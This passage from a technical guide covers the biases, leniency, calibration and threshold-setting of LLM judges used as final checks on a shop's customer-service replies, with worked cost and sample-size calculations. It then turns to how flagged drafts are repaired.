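After the word-counting loop brought all the summaries to a similar length, the average length gap between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one, but the longer summary still won 57% of decided pairs. One extra word is unlikely to affect a judge's choice, so the remaining preference may come from something else, such as which model wrote the summary.

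Soumik's test, though the smallest of the three, is therefore the best evidence that some judges reward padding itself. The fall from 74% to 57% is better explained by the combined effect of removing padding and restoring missing content.

### Length when the judge sees one response

The few direct tests suggest that when a judge scores one response on its own instead of comparing it with others, length matters less, or shorter responses score higher. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation between a response's length and its score was at most 0.15. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of two specially trained models, but did not score higher for it. The questions were technical, which may have made extra words less likely to impress the judge.

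*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) altered superficial features of responses and measured how seven judges' scores changed. Alterations meant to lower the score had a substantial effect, but those meant to raise it had a negligible one. If this holds in a product, superficial features will cause judges to flag good responses more often than they cause them to pass bad ones.

Reward models, which give each response a single number, can now score long answers too low. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) prepared three answers to each of a set of school maths problems: a correct one of about 170 words, a wrong one of similar length, and a padded correct one of about 480 words. An unbiased model should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

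None of the five reward models passed this test. The oldest did no better than chance with answers of normal length but often preferred the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded, so a short wrong answer could outscore a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. The models also penalised caution, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

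Fein and colleagues reduced the length effect by editing the models' internal activity. They averaged the activity for padded and for concise answers, and took the difference as the direction that represents length. If **h** is the activity for a new response and **p** is that direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected activity is

**h** − (**p** · **h**) **p**.

This narrowed the gap without making the models less accurate on concise answers, but it works only if the company can edit the model's internal activity.

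*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* describes a simpler correction that works on the scores alone. It estimates the effect of length from the average score of responses of similar length, then subtracts that effect. This improved the performance of 33 reward models on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points. The correction would also remove any part of a longer response's score that came from being more complete.

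The shop can avoid that problem if its staff have rated some replies, because their ratings already reflect how useful the content is. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating requests written by language learners, subtracts the human score from the judge's score for each response, then tests whether the difference grows with length.

In its example, which uses simulated data with a length effect built in, the judge's score rose by 0.23 points relative to the human score for every additional 9.5 words. Length correlated at 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the judge's. The usual tests of reliability and agreement had not revealed the problem. A reply 19 words longer than average would gain almost half a point over its human rating, which could be enough for it to pass.

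Long responses may also get lenient treatment because the checking model misses more of their errors. *Penalizing Length* (2025) cites a study by Domhan and Zhu in which models that check translations marked fewer errors when the text was longer. For the shop, a false promise would then be harder to catch in a long reply than in a short one.

Ordinary code can enforce a length limit, but a sensible limit depends on the question. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each of 304 simple requests and counted the extra characters in a model's response. The shop could do this for its most common questions. It would not work for an unusual complaint, because nobody knows in advance how long a good reply should be.

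### Formatting

Soumik also tested whether judges prefer markdown, the marks that produce headings, bullet points and bold type. Each of 50 pairs gave the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and the judges saw every pair in both orders. The score works like the padding score, and a positive value means the judges preferred markdown.

| Judge | All topics | Maths | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
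| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

These preferences are larger than the same judges' preferences for padding, except for Llama's. Some of this could be good judgment, since a numbered list can make a calculation easier to follow. To find out, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions in 30 pairs without knowing which position held the markdown. They preferred markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%.

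The 57% figure for people comes from only 60 choices, so it is not clearly different from an even split. The two people agreed with each other on just 53% of pairs, and one of them had designed the study. Even so, the gap between people and the judges with the strongest preference is too large to dismiss.

The test does not show how much markdown raises the score of a response that a judge scores on its own. This matters particularly to the shop because, if its chat window cannot display markdown, a judge that rewards markdown would favour replies in which customers see stray asterisks.

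Telling the judges to reason step by step reduced the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. The same instruction made some judges more favourable to padding, so a team that adds it should test for both preferences. Soumik also recommends putting all responses into the same format before judging, though the study did not measure the effect. A final check could do this with a few lines of code that strip the formatting marks from the judge's copy. The product would then need a separate rule to check the formatting.

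### The order of two responses

A judge comparing two answers should choose the same one when their order is reversed. Norman and colleagues counted how often 17 judges changed their verdict. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.9% for Qwen3 8B on MT-Bench, and from 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 38% for GPT-4o-mini on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Most judges changed their verdict more often on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, but two of the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did so less often.

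Soumik found almost no position preference, with scores of at most 0.04, but the test was easy because the judges compared two identical answers and could declare a tie. Norman and colleagues used pairs of answers that differed and found a clear position preference in one of the same judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Zarei and colleagues gave judges a hard choice by requiring them to pick between two summaries of about equal length and similar content. Reversing the order changed the preferred summary in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A judge that chose at random would change its preference in about half of the pairs.

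In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders about 52 times as often as it picked the second in both. When the article came last, the model leaned towards the second. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they find little difference in quality.

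The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and record a tie if the two verdicts differ. Soumik measured how this changed agreement with people on MT-Bench and accuracy on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer has superficially attractive features.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
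| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |

Swapping the order of the answers helped a little on MT-Bench, where people called about a quarter of the pairs a tie. All five judges did worse with swapping on LLMBar, where one answer is always better and every tie is therefore an error.

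On MT-Bench, combining both orders with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, but did not improve Gemini 2.5 Pro's. On LLMBar, the same combination lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%.

Zarei and colleagues let the judge answer "equal" and had it reflect before deciding on each criterion. Together, these changes cut disagreement between its verdicts under the two response orders by 44% to 65%. The study had no human verdicts, so it measured only consistency, which would be perfect even if the judge always answered "equal".

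A final check that scores drafts one at a time needs none of these remedies, but the problem returns if the product writes several drafts and has a judge choose among them. The finding about layout may also apply to scoring a single draft, since a prompt can place the returns policy before or after it. The shop could test whether the placement changes the score by running its labelled drafts through both versions of the prompt.

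### A model's own writing

Many products use the same model, or a closely related one, to write and check responses. If a model favours its own writing, the check will miss more bad drafts. OpenAI suspected this problem in its GDPval grader, which agreed less with experts when it graded responses from the company's own stronger models.

A model's preference for its own writing is difficult to measure because a strong model's answers may actually be better. A judge that rates its own answers highly may also rate other models' answers highly. In early results from Dubois and colleagues, Mistral Large won 45.5% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo when it was itself the judge, but only 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo judged. However, every challenger to GPT-4 Turbo had a higher win rate with Mistral Large as judge, including GPT-3.5, whose rate rose from 19.3% to 28.9%.

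*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a baseline for self-preference, which tests whether a judge favours its own wrong answer more than a similarly wrong answer from another model of comparable ability.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, applied much the same idea to judges that score one response against yes-or-no criteria, as a final check does. Two of their benchmarks have criteria that a program can verify, so the right verdict is known. For each judge they took the criteria that a response really failed and counted how many the judge wrongly marked as met. They then calculated

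ratio = miss rate on the judge's own responses / average miss rate on unrelated models' responses.

A ratio of 1 means no preference. In the headphones shop example, a judge that misses 30% of other models' bad drafts and has a ratio of 1.3 would miss 39% of its own, so its catch rate would fall from 70% to 61% for its own drafts.

| Judge | IFEval (simple instructions) | LiveCodeBench (programs) | HealthBench (medical advice) |
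|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above 1 statistically, and GPT-5 was not one of them because it made too few errors. On programs, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20.15, but it was also the most accurate judge, correct on 97% of verdicts, so the ratio compares its misses on its own code with a very low miss rate on other models' code. The ratio stayed high when Pombal and colleagues compared only responses of similar difficulty, except among the easiest.

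A model can rate its own work too highly even if it has no preference for its own style. If it misread a problem when writing a program, it may misread the problem again when checking the program. Either way, a final check by the same model may fail on the drafts that most need an independent review.

Pombal and colleagues found that models' preference for their own writing was much stronger in pairwise comparison than in single-response scoring. On HealthBench, where they had to use a majority vote of five judges as the reference, GPT-5 scored its own answers about four or five points out of 100 too high, relative to how it scored other models' answers. The effect was larger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy. It was also larger for criteria that describe a fault.

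*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports the same tendency in medical question answering. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, so hiding the names is not much of a remedy.

Other studies find no preference for a model's own work. In a study by Zarei and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120b wrote and judged summaries, and overall it did not favour its own more than the other judges did. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models score selections that they and the other models had made. The raw scores suggested that models favoured their own selections, Kimi K2.6 most of all, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After adjusting for such differences in quality,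 the study found no significant preference.

That result is an average over ten judges that varied considerably, so one of them could still have a strong preference. A shop normally uses a single judge, so it can learn little from the average. The tasks also differ, and a model has less chance to repeat its own mistake when choosing between summaries than when checking whether a program works.

Using a judge from another family should help, just as a second model often catches a factual error that the first one repeats, but such a judge can still be biased. When Pombal and colleagues compared judges' scores for GPT-5's medical answers with the reference, Claude Sonnet 4.5's were about two points too high and Gemma 3 27B's about seven and a half points too low. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, even models from other companies.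 A panel of judges from five families was at least as accurate on IFEval as its individual members and showed less preference for any member's writing, though some preference remained. The panel needs five calls per draft.

The shop can measure the ratio for its own judge by testing it on two sets of bad drafts with similar faults, one from the model the shop uses and one from an unrelated model. If the judge misses clearly more of the first set, the catch rate that a vendor or benchmark reports for other models' responses will overstate how well the judge catches the shop's own bad drafts.

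## Choosing the pass mark

A judge is lenient if it tends to pass responses that people would fail. One example is a judge that misses more of its own model's mistakes. Leniency determines how many bad responses get past a check, so a company needs to measure it before choosing a pass mark.

### Lenient and severe judges

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured leniency on a teaching task at the National University of Singapore. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, mostly because it suggested something incorrect.

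Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the experts on about 91% of items, slightly less than a judge that passed everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest catch rate, 53.5%, but it wrongly rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback, more than any other judge. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid items. The task is hard because a judge has to work out what a student's program does. Newer models may do better.

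Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found that two judges small enough to run on a company's own computers were lenient. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100 and agreed closely. On average, Llama 3 8B scored the answers 23 points higher than the people did, and Qwen2.5 7B 9.5 points higher. Raising the pass mark by 23 points would not make Llama a good check, because its scores correlated only 0.28 with the human scores. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so many were probably poor, which left more room to score them too high than too low.

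Other judges are too severe. Rao's comparison of decision models with general-purpose judges used seven sets of responses that people had rated, mostly on ordered levels. On six of the seven, Jev and all three general-purpose judges gave lower average scores than people did. The gap was widest for essays by language learners, where 36.3% of the human scores were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% of any of these judges' scores. Rounding exaggerates that gap, because nearly half of the human scores were averages halfway between two levels, which Rao rounded up. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' rubric left out. A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, gave lower average scores than people on only four of the seven sets.

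A judge can be harsh on one criterion but not on another. Haldar and colleagues tested two judges on news summaries. Both gave high scores for consistency, as the experts did, but scored fluency much lower than the experts did.

Part of the explanation may be that judges avoid the ends of a scale, a pattern that *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites from several earlier studies. Such a judge scores poor responses too high and good ones too low. The error in the pass rate also depends on how many of the responses are good. The judge in Lee and colleagues' example accepts 30% of bad responses and rejects 10% of good ones. These errors cancel out, giving the correct pass rate, only when 75% of the responses are good. The pass rate is too high if fewer are good and too low if more are.

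The headphones shop's judge could therefore pass fewer replies than its staff would and still let through 30% of the bad ones. To choose a pass mark, the shop needs the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate, which an average score can't provide.

### How many bad replies get through

Suppose the shop's assistant writes 10,000 replies and 5% of them are bad. The check catches 60% of the bad replies and flags 5% of the good ones. It flags 300 of the 500 bad replies and 475 of the 9,500 good ones, or 775 in total. It releases the other 9,225, of which 200 (2.2%) are bad.

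The table shows the same check with different shares of bad replies.

| Bad replies before the check | Flagged, out of 10,000 | Share of flagged replies that are bad | Share of released replies that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 555 | 11% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 610 | 20% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 775 | 39% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 1,050 | 57% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 75% | 9.5% |

In every row, the check removes a little over half of the bad replies, but false alarms take up more of the reviewers' time as these replies become rarer.

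A more lenient judge would help much less. With a catch rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, as in the Singapore study, it would flag 505 of the 10,000 replies in the 5% row, and 3.9% of the released replies would still be bad. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates would reduce that to 2.8%, but would produce about 1,540 false alarms.

### When escalation is worth its cost

Raising the pass mark catches more bad replies and stops more good ones, so the right level depends on what each error costs. Let *q* be the probability that a reply is bad, *L* the cost of releasing a bad reply, and *E* the cost of escalating a reply to a person. Releasing the reply costs *q* × *L* on average. Escalating it costs *E*, whether the reply is good or bad. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

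*q* > *E* / *L*.

If escalation costs the shop $3 in staff time and delay, and a false promise costs $60, the shop should escalate any reply with more than a 5% chance of being bad. This threshold is correct only if employees fix every bad reply escalated to them. If they fix only 80%, the threshold rises to 3 / (0.8 × 60), or 6.25%. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), Kotte traces this kind of rule to Chow's 1970 work on systems that can decline to answer.

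To apply the rule, the shop needs to know how often replies with a given score are bad. Suppose its judge scores replies from 0 to 10, and the 10,000 replies divide like this:

| Judge's score | Replies | Bad replies | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 7,000 | 70 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 1,725 | 70 | 4.1% |
| 7 | 500 | 60 | 12.0% |
| 5–6 | 475 | 120 | 25.3% |
| Below 5 | 300 | 180 | 60.0% |

A pass mark of 7 gives the check from the previous example. Replies that score exactly 7 are bad 12% of the time, which is above the 5% threshold, so the shop would save money by escalating them too, even though only 2.2% of all released replies are bad.

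| Pass mark | Escalated | Bad replies released | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 775 | 200 | $14,325 |
| 8 | 1,275 | 140 | $12,225 |
| 9 | 3,000 | 70 | $13,200 |

With no check, the 500 bad replies would cost $30,000. A pass mark of 8 costs the least, and 9 is too strict because most of the extra replies it escalates are good.

The best pass mark also depends on how often the assistant gives bad replies. If only 1% of replies were bad and the judge's behaviour stayed the same, a reply that scored 7 would have about a 2.5% chance of being bad. The shop should then lower the pass mark to 7.

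Different faults justify different pass marks. If an awkward tone costs the shop $1 and escalation costs $3, no reply is worth escalating for tone alone. Even a very small chance of a false promise about a $2,000 order would justify escalation. Vendors' defaults, such as 0.7 for AWS's groundedness check, can't reflect these costs.

### Whether a judge's confidence can be trusted

The cost rule can use a judge's own probabilities instead of the table of scores only if those probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the replies to which the judge gives a 5% chance of being bad are bad. Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error. They group verdicts by the judge's stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

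General-purpose judges have often been badly calibrated. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) had GPT-4 Turbo choose between paired chatbot answers from AlpacaEval. The model agreed with people 72% of the time, but its calibration error was 0.22, mainly because it was overconfident. Asking it to state its confidence worked no better than reading its token probabilities. The much smaller Mistral 7B had an error of 0.37 with token probabilities and 0.41 with stated confidence.

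Decision models did better in Rao's tests on yes-or-no criteria. Jev's calibration error was between 0.06 and 0.10. The Decider's was 0.08 on chemistry answers and 0.15 on medical conversations, where it was overconfident.

The judge's probabilities also have to separate bad replies from good ones, which good calibration does not guarantee. If 5% of the shop's replies are bad, a judge that gives every reply a 5% chance of being bad is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the bad ones. On the learner essays, Jev was just as likely to be wrong when its confidence was high as when it was low.

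### Thresholds with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues developed a method for a judge that picks the better of two responses. The judge gives a verdict only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. The method sets this threshold from labelled data, so the judge's probabilities do not have to be correct.

The method starts with a better measure of confidence. Jung and colleagues show the judge a few examples of one person's preferences and ask for a verdict. They repeat this with up to five sets of examples, each representing a different person, and average the probabilities. This reduced GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error on AlpacaEval from 0.22 to 0.10.

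They then take a few hundred comparisons that people have labelled, usually 500, and start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999. Among the *n* comparisons that reach it, they count the *k* cases where the judge disagrees with the human majority. From these they calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate:

*R*⁺ = the largest *R* for which *P*(Binomial(*n*, *R*) ≤ *k*) ≥ *δ*.

They set *δ*, the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, at 10%. If the bound is below the target, they lower the threshold slightly and test again. They stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

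Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement. If the judge disagrees on 12 of 200 comparisons, the observed rate is 6% and the upper bound is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. With 16 disagreements, the observed rate is 8%, but the bound is about 11.1%, so it fails.

On Chatbot Arena conversations, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people 78% of the time when it judged every comparison. With a target of 85%, the method accepted 63% of the comparisons, using cheaper judges for most of them, and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When the threshold was instead set where GPT-4 Turbo's observed agreement was high enough, the target was met in only 54% of splits. People also disagreed more on the comparisons where the judges abstained, so the method seems to abstain on the right comparisons.

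The guarantee depends on the labelled comparisons coming from the same population as the new ones. The method works best when higher confidence means less disagreement. If confidence orders the cases badly, the search may stop early and accept few of them. Kotte proves that a closely related search keeps its guarantee even then.

A judge that passes everything can meet an agreement target when most replies are good, so for a final check the shop should instead apply the same bound to the share of released replies that are bad. To show with 95% confidence that this share is at most 1%, it would need to find no bad replies among 299 randomly chosen released ones, or no more than three among 773.

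### Newer methods and their limits

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, adapted the method to judges that mark a single answer as correct or incorrect. If the judge is not confident enough, it searches the web and tries again with a second threshold, then abstains if it is still unsure. The average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set.

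The share of verdicts that the method could accept depended heavily on the error target and the type of question. When Qwen3-14B judged a smaller model's answers to trivia questions, the method could accept 21% of its verdicts with a 5% error target, 78% with a 10% target and all of them with a 20% target. On questions that require combining several facts, the figures were 2%, 26% and 86%. The judges were small models, and another model supplied the "correct" labels by comparing answers with references. The search tries many pairs of thresholds, which weakens the formal guarantee, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for this.

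*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that choose among up to 20 responses. As the number of responses grew, higher confidence was less likely to mean closer agreement with people. The paper's method first selects a shortlist that probably contains the response people prefer, then picks from it only if the judge is confident. This would help a product that generates several drafts, but not a check on a single response. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) extends the approach to several judges comparing pairs of responses.

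No method can reach a strict target without withholding some replies. If a share *μ* of replies is bad and the target for released replies is *α*, Kotte shows that a check must withhold at least

(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*).

The shop has 5% bad replies and a target of 1%, so it must withhold at least 0.04 / 0.99, or about 4%, of its replies. Only a check that ranked every bad reply below every good one could achieve that minimum. To reach the same target, the judge in the table of scores would need a pass mark of 9, which would withhold 30% of replies.

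### Estimating the true share of bad replies

The shop can also apply the earlier correction for the share of good responses to the replies that its check flags. The share that the check flags, *g*, consists of bad replies that it catches and good ones that it flags by mistake. If *d* is the true share of bad replies, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

*g* = *c* × *d* + *f* × (1 − *d*),

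which gives

*d* = (*g* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

In the shop's case, *d* = (0.0775 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.05, which is the correct answer. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for the share of good responses. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978.

When bad replies are rare, the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same flags would imply that 6.7% of replies were bad, and if it were 6%, they would imply 3.2%. A ten-point error in the catch rate matters less, since a true rate of 50% would imply 6.1%.

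Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the standard error is

√[*g*(1 − *g*)/*n* + *d*² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *d*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₂] / (*c* − *f*),

where *n* is the number of replies checked, *m*₁ the number of labelled bad replies and *m*₂ the number of labelled good ones. With 10,000 checked replies and 100 labelled replies of each kind, the shop's estimate would be 5% plus or minus 7.5 points, which is no use. With 1,900 labelled good replies instead of 100, the margin would fall to about 2.1 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten responses of each kind first, then using the early error rates to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

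*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction is unreliable when the catch rate is not much higher than the false-alarm rate. For a judge that catches 25% of bad replies and wrongly flags 4% of good ones, the formula divides by 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes an error of almost five points in the estimate. An alternative called PPI++ takes the share of bad replies in a labelled sample and adjusts it according to how much the judge's flag rate in the sample differs from its overall flag rate. In Fiedler's simulations, this method was much more reliable with weak judges, but it needs labelled replies from the product itself.

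### How many bad replies to label

A catch rate is more reliable when it is measured on more bad replies. For each number of bad replies, the table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for an observed catch rate of 60%, and how many randomly chosen replies the shop's staff would have to read to find that many bad ones.

| Labelled bad replies | Margin of error | Replies to read if 5% are bad | Replies to read if 1% are bad |
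|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±19 points | 500 | 2,500 |
| 50 | ±14 points | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | ±5 points | 8,000 | 40,000 |

About 100 bad replies is a reasonable minimum for measuring a check's catch rate, since with 25 the shop could not distinguish a rate of 45% from one of 75%. Even a check that caught all 20 bad replies in a small sample could have a true catch rate of only 86%.

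Reading only the replies that the check flags would be quicker, but it would leave out every bad reply that the check released. The shop could also insert errors into good replies, but the measured catch rate would probably be too high, for the same reason as in the hallucination benchmarks with invented errors. Complaints and corrected replies are a better source of bad replies, though they overrepresent the errors that customers notice.

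*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends at least 100 test examples for an early-stage product, including deliberately difficult ones. A random sample of 100 of the shop's replies would contain only about five bad ones, so staff would have to add more bad replies.

Sierra's *Who monitors the monitors?* describes a commercial version of this process for judges that review conversations after they happen. Staff label real conversations, several models judge them, and staff revise the definition of each problem until the models agree consistently. Sierra gives no catch rates or false-alarm rates for the finished judges.

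### When to measure again

A measured catch rate applies to one judge, one product and one group of users, and any of these can change. Vendors sometimes update a model without changing its name. Rao warns that repeating the tests could give different verdicts, because most of the requests did not specify a fixed model version. The shop should use a fixed version where the vendor offers one. It can also keep a set of labelled replies and run them through the judge regularly. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run after every change.

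Changes to the product can be just as important. After Commey added general rules to a prompt for answering questions from documents, 9 of 30 answers from Qwen 2.5 passed the tests, down from 26. A change like this alters the share of bad replies, and therefore the best pass mark, even if the judge is as accurate as before.

A judge's accuracy, like a groundedness detector's, can change when a different model writes the replies. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions from two models. The judge's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' results with the judge's error rates for just one of them could make the better model appear worse.

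Lee and colleagues show that old error rates remain valid if the judge's verdict depends only on whether a response is correct. That condition clearly did not hold in Fiedler's biology test. It seems to have held better in the Singapore study, where Jain and colleagues used labelled feedback from five models to estimate the share of valid feedback from a sixth, with an error of at most 1.2 points. The shop can't know in advance whether the condition will hold, so it should label new replies whenever it changes the assistant's model.

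Users may also start asking about a new product, or send longer and more complicated complaints. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another where the model's error rate was above the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 cases, and adjusting them gradually from feedback did not fix this. Smaller changes can be harmless. Jung and colleagues still met their targets in more than 90% of trials when the labelled and new responses came from different models. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later and found many different pages, but the error rates stayed below the targets.

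The flag rate is a useful warning sign and easy to monitor, but it doesn't show why it changed. If the shop's flag rate rises from 7.75% to 10%, the share of bad replies may have risen from 5% to 9%, or the false-alarm rate may have risen from 5% to about 7.4%. The flag rate could also stay the same while the assistant gets worse and the judge becomes more lenient. Only new human labels on both released and flagged replies can distinguish these cases.

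A small weekly sample can take time to reveal a problem. If staff read 200 released replies a week and 2.2% are bad, they will find about four. If the true share doubles, they should find about nine. But in more than one week in five they would find six or fewer, which would not look unusual. Over four weeks, the expected numbers are about 17 and 35, which are much easier to tell apart.

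## What happens after a response fails

When the headphones draft fails its check, the shop can edit it, ask the model for a new one, consult a second judge, or hand the conversation to an employee. The cost calculations so far assumed that an employee handles every flagged reply. That is slow and expensive, so companies try to automate part of the work.

### Editing the draft

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compares three ways of editing the 916 answers that its detector flagged. When a claim had less than a 50% estimated chance of being supported, the first method deleted it, the second replaced it with a passage from the source, and the third had a model rewrite it.

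In one case, an answer correctly said that a woman could go to prison for 15 years, but added an arrest date that was not in the source text. Deleting the claim also removed the prison term, while rewriting it removed only the date.

Deletion kept 64.3% of the text on average, and rewriting kept 80.1%. Llama 3.1 70B flagged unsupported content in 91.4% of the answers before any edits, 65.3% after deletion and 70.5% after rewriting. Two other judges also flagged fewer answers after deletion than after rewriting, but their figures differed widely, and one still flagged 97.7% of the rewritten answers.

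The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers, out of 916, in which human annotators had found no hallucination. Its claim checker was oversensitive, because about 60% of the flagged claims that the researchers could compare with the annotations were fine. Some edits were also plainly bad. In a restaurant description, for example, the system replaced a claim about the ambience with a sentence about the menu.

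The study did not measure whether the edited answers were still useful. Deletion works better for an optional extra, such as an invented offer of a free courier, than for the refund promise.

### Sending the draft back with feedback

*An Actor-Critic Approach to Reduce Hallucinations* (Parfenov, 2025) describes how Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent, handled drafts that failed a groundedness check. The checking model quoted each unsupported sentence and gave a reason. The writing model then received its draft with these comments and an instruction not to repeat the mistakes. If the answer still failed after three rounds, it went to a customer representative.

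In one example, the draft told a customer to expect a password-reset code by text message, but according to the help pages, the code comes by email. The second draft corrected this.

Intercom tested the method on 148 known hallucinations. The method removed 75% of them and escalated 19%, mostly because the help pages lacked the information the customer wanted. In the other 6%, the writing model reworded the false claim and the checker passed it. Every case that went to a third round ended in escalation.

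All the test cases were hallucinations, so the results do not include a false-alarm rate or show how often a rewrite spoils a good answer. Intercom also used the checker itself to find some of the cases, so hallucinations it tends to miss are probably underrepresented, and the 6% may be too low.

Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, works out when a retry is worthwhile. Let *R* be the share of flagged bad answers that a retry repairs, and *D* the share of flagged good answers that it damages. If the product replaces every flagged answer with its retry, the number of correct answers rises only when the share of flagged answers that really are bad is greater than

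*D* / (*R* + *D*).

Hegde tested this on 1,319 school maths problems with LLaMA-2-7B, an old and weak model. The detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong. Retries repaired 58 of the 473 wrong answers and damaged 50 of the 67 correct ones, a net gain of eight. At those rates, retrying breaks even when 85.9% of flagged answers are wrong, and the detector only just exceeded that with 87.6%. Even a perfect detector would have gained only about 66 answers from 540 retries, because so few retries worked. A current model would probably repair more answers and damage fewer, but a team can measure both rates and apply the same formula.

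Specific feedback seems to help. On Hegde's training questions, retries succeeded 18.5% of the time when they included a diagnosis of the error, and 15.1% when they didn't. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) identifies the type of error and the earliest step that went wrong, then fixes the format, redoes the reasoning or repeats the search. In one setup, this repaired 21.8% of failed answers, compared with 13.9% for a competing method. If the shop's search had missed the returns policy, a new search might help, but asking for a better-worded draft would not.

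### Retrying until a draft passes

A retry can also make the released replies worse on average. Suppose 90% of questions to the shop are easy and never produce a bad draft. The other 10% are hard and produce a bad draft half the time, so 5% of first drafts are bad. The check flags 60% of bad drafts and 5% of good ones.

As in the earlier example, the check flags 775 of 10,000 first drafts, and 2.2% of the first drafts that pass are bad. Hard questions make up 10% of all questions but 42% of the flagged ones, so second drafts are bad far more often than first drafts. Even among drafts that pass the check, 10% of second drafts and 23% of third drafts are bad.

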